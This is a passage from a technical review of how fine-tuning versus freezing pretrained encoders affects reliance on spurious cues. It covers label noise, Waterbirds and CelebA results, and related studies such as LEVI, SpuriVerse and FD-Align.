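| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

(These figures are the lower of the accuracies on land and on water backgrounds, with both kinds of bird pooled, so they are not comparable with worst-group accuracy over four groups.)

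The fine-tuned encoder started to fall behind the frozen one at between 4% and 6% label noise, close to the 5% at which the labels become noisier than the cue. CelebA did not show such a clean reversal. With the cue wrong for 6% of the training images, fine-tuning still improved worst-group accuracy by 0.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong, down from 2.5 points with clean labels.

Wrong labels could also damage an encoder even without a spurious cue. Another experiment by Ye and colleagues separates the two effects by pairing small photographs with digits and varying both kinds of noise from 0% to 20%. Fine-tuning improved the retrained probe by up to 6.7 points when the photograph predicted the label better than the digit did, and worsened it by up to 12 points when the digit was the better predictor. With label noise held fixed, the result got worse as the digit became more reliable,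 so the cue contributes to the damage.

Methods that concentrate on misclassified examples lost more accuracy when labels were noisy. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of one such method, Just Train Twice, fell from 93.3% to 78.6% as the share of flipped labels rose to 10%, while that of standard fine-tuning fell from 95.0% to 87.6%.

A cue can also change a network's behavior without erasing its pretrained abilities. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small transformer to count letters in strings and then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In the biased fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could count the a's and add one.

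When pretraining had included very little counting of b's, the fine-tuned network did well only on strings with this pattern. Yet a linear probe on its intermediate layers could still recover the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. At the lower of two learning rates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the network's ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues call the added behaviour a wrapper, meaning a small, local change on top of an older capability. The probe did worse when pretraining had included little counting of b's and fine-tuning used the higher learning rate, which was a tenth of the pretraining rate.

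When the network had more practice counting b during pretraining and the fine-tuning data contained some exceptions to the pattern, it learned to count b correctly with or without the cue. This agrees with the results on birds. An encoder that already has a good core feature is less likely to depend on the cue, and a few exceptions in the training data help it further.

### Cues that come from pretraining

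A network can keep relying on a spurious cue even after fine-tuning on data that don't contain it. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, explain why with a linear model, an argument they credit to Xue and colleagues. Suppose the prediction is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is a cue, $x_2$ is a core feature and pretraining has left $w_1$ different from zero. If the cue is absent from the fine-tuning data, $x_1$ is always zero. As in feature distortion, training can't change the model's response to a direction in which its data never vary, so $w_1$ keeps its old value. For example, a network that associates ducks with ponds will not unlearn this from pictures of ducks on plain backgrounds.

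The argument applies only when the cue is absent. If the cue is present but varies in a way unrelated to the label or the core feature, its best weight is zero, and gradient descent moves $w_1$ towards zero. Pictures of ducks on many different backgrounds therefore remove the association better than pictures with no background.

A new probe trained on data without the cue avoids the problem only if the encoder keeps the cue in a separate feature. That feature is always zero in training, so a probe that starts from zero weights gives it no weight. But suppose the encoder's only feature is $x_2 + 0.5x_1$, where $x_1$ is the cue and $x_2$ determines the label. A weight of 1 fits the training labels perfectly, but when the cue reappears, half its value is added to every prediction.

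If the fine-tuning data contain a different spurious cue from the pretraining data, the network can end up relying on both. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned T5 language models to recommend films and products and tested them under 20 distribution shifts, where they did worse than both the pretrained models and models trained from scratch. Reliance on both sets of cues would explain this, although damage to useful pretrained features could too. Their remedy combines the layers of the pretrained network with a small network trained from scratch, which can't carry over cues from pretraining.

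### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders on the same data

Izmailov and colleagues compared encoders before and after fine-tuning, fitting a balanced probe in both cases. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 88.2% to 92.9%. For ConvNext Large, a stronger network pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes, it rose only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Those classes include many of the bird species in Waterbirds, so the frozen encoder already had the core features. ConvNext's gain was small even though the fine-tuned encoders learned from an extra 4,795 labelled images.

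On portraits, satellite images and chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved accuracy on the worst group for every encoder tested. On CelebA, the best reported result was 88.3% for a frozen encoder and 92.2% for a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on CelebA also made gender harder to read from the features of many encoders, even though gender was the spurious cue. Training on biased labels therefore doesn't always strengthen the cue in the encoder's features.

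Freezing is the better choice when the encoder already separates the classes by their core features, or when the labels are less reliable than the cue. Fine-tuning is more promising when the encoder lacks the core features, the labels are mostly correct and the training set includes some exceptions to the cue. These comparisons all assume balanced data for the final classifier. Without it, the ResNet-50 that reached 92.9% on Waterbirds drops back to about 70% or 75%.

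Someone who doesn't know how noisy the labels are could use both frozen and fine-tuned features. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the half-frozen encoder stayed within 0.2 points of the better of the frozen and fine-tuned encoders at every noise level and sometimes beat both. It takes about twice as much compute to run because it needs two copies of the network.

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely less on spurious cues if the training data contradict enough of them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on mixtures of ordinary examples and examples where a spurious cue misleads. As the share of misleading examples rose, both models became more accurate on kinds of cue that were not in the training data, but less accurate on ordinary questions, where following a cue often gives the right answer.

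Constraining the encoder during fine-tuning is another option when labels are scarce. In *FD-Align*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP on 16 ImageNet images per class while penalising changes in how its image features compare with descriptions of context, such as the style of a picture. The penalty raised accuracy from 64.9% to 66.4% on ImageNet and from 42.2% to 43.5% on sketches. Without it, fine-tuning did no better on sketches than CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which scored 42.3%. These are average accuracies, so they don't show whether the method helps on groups where a spurious cue misleads the classifier.
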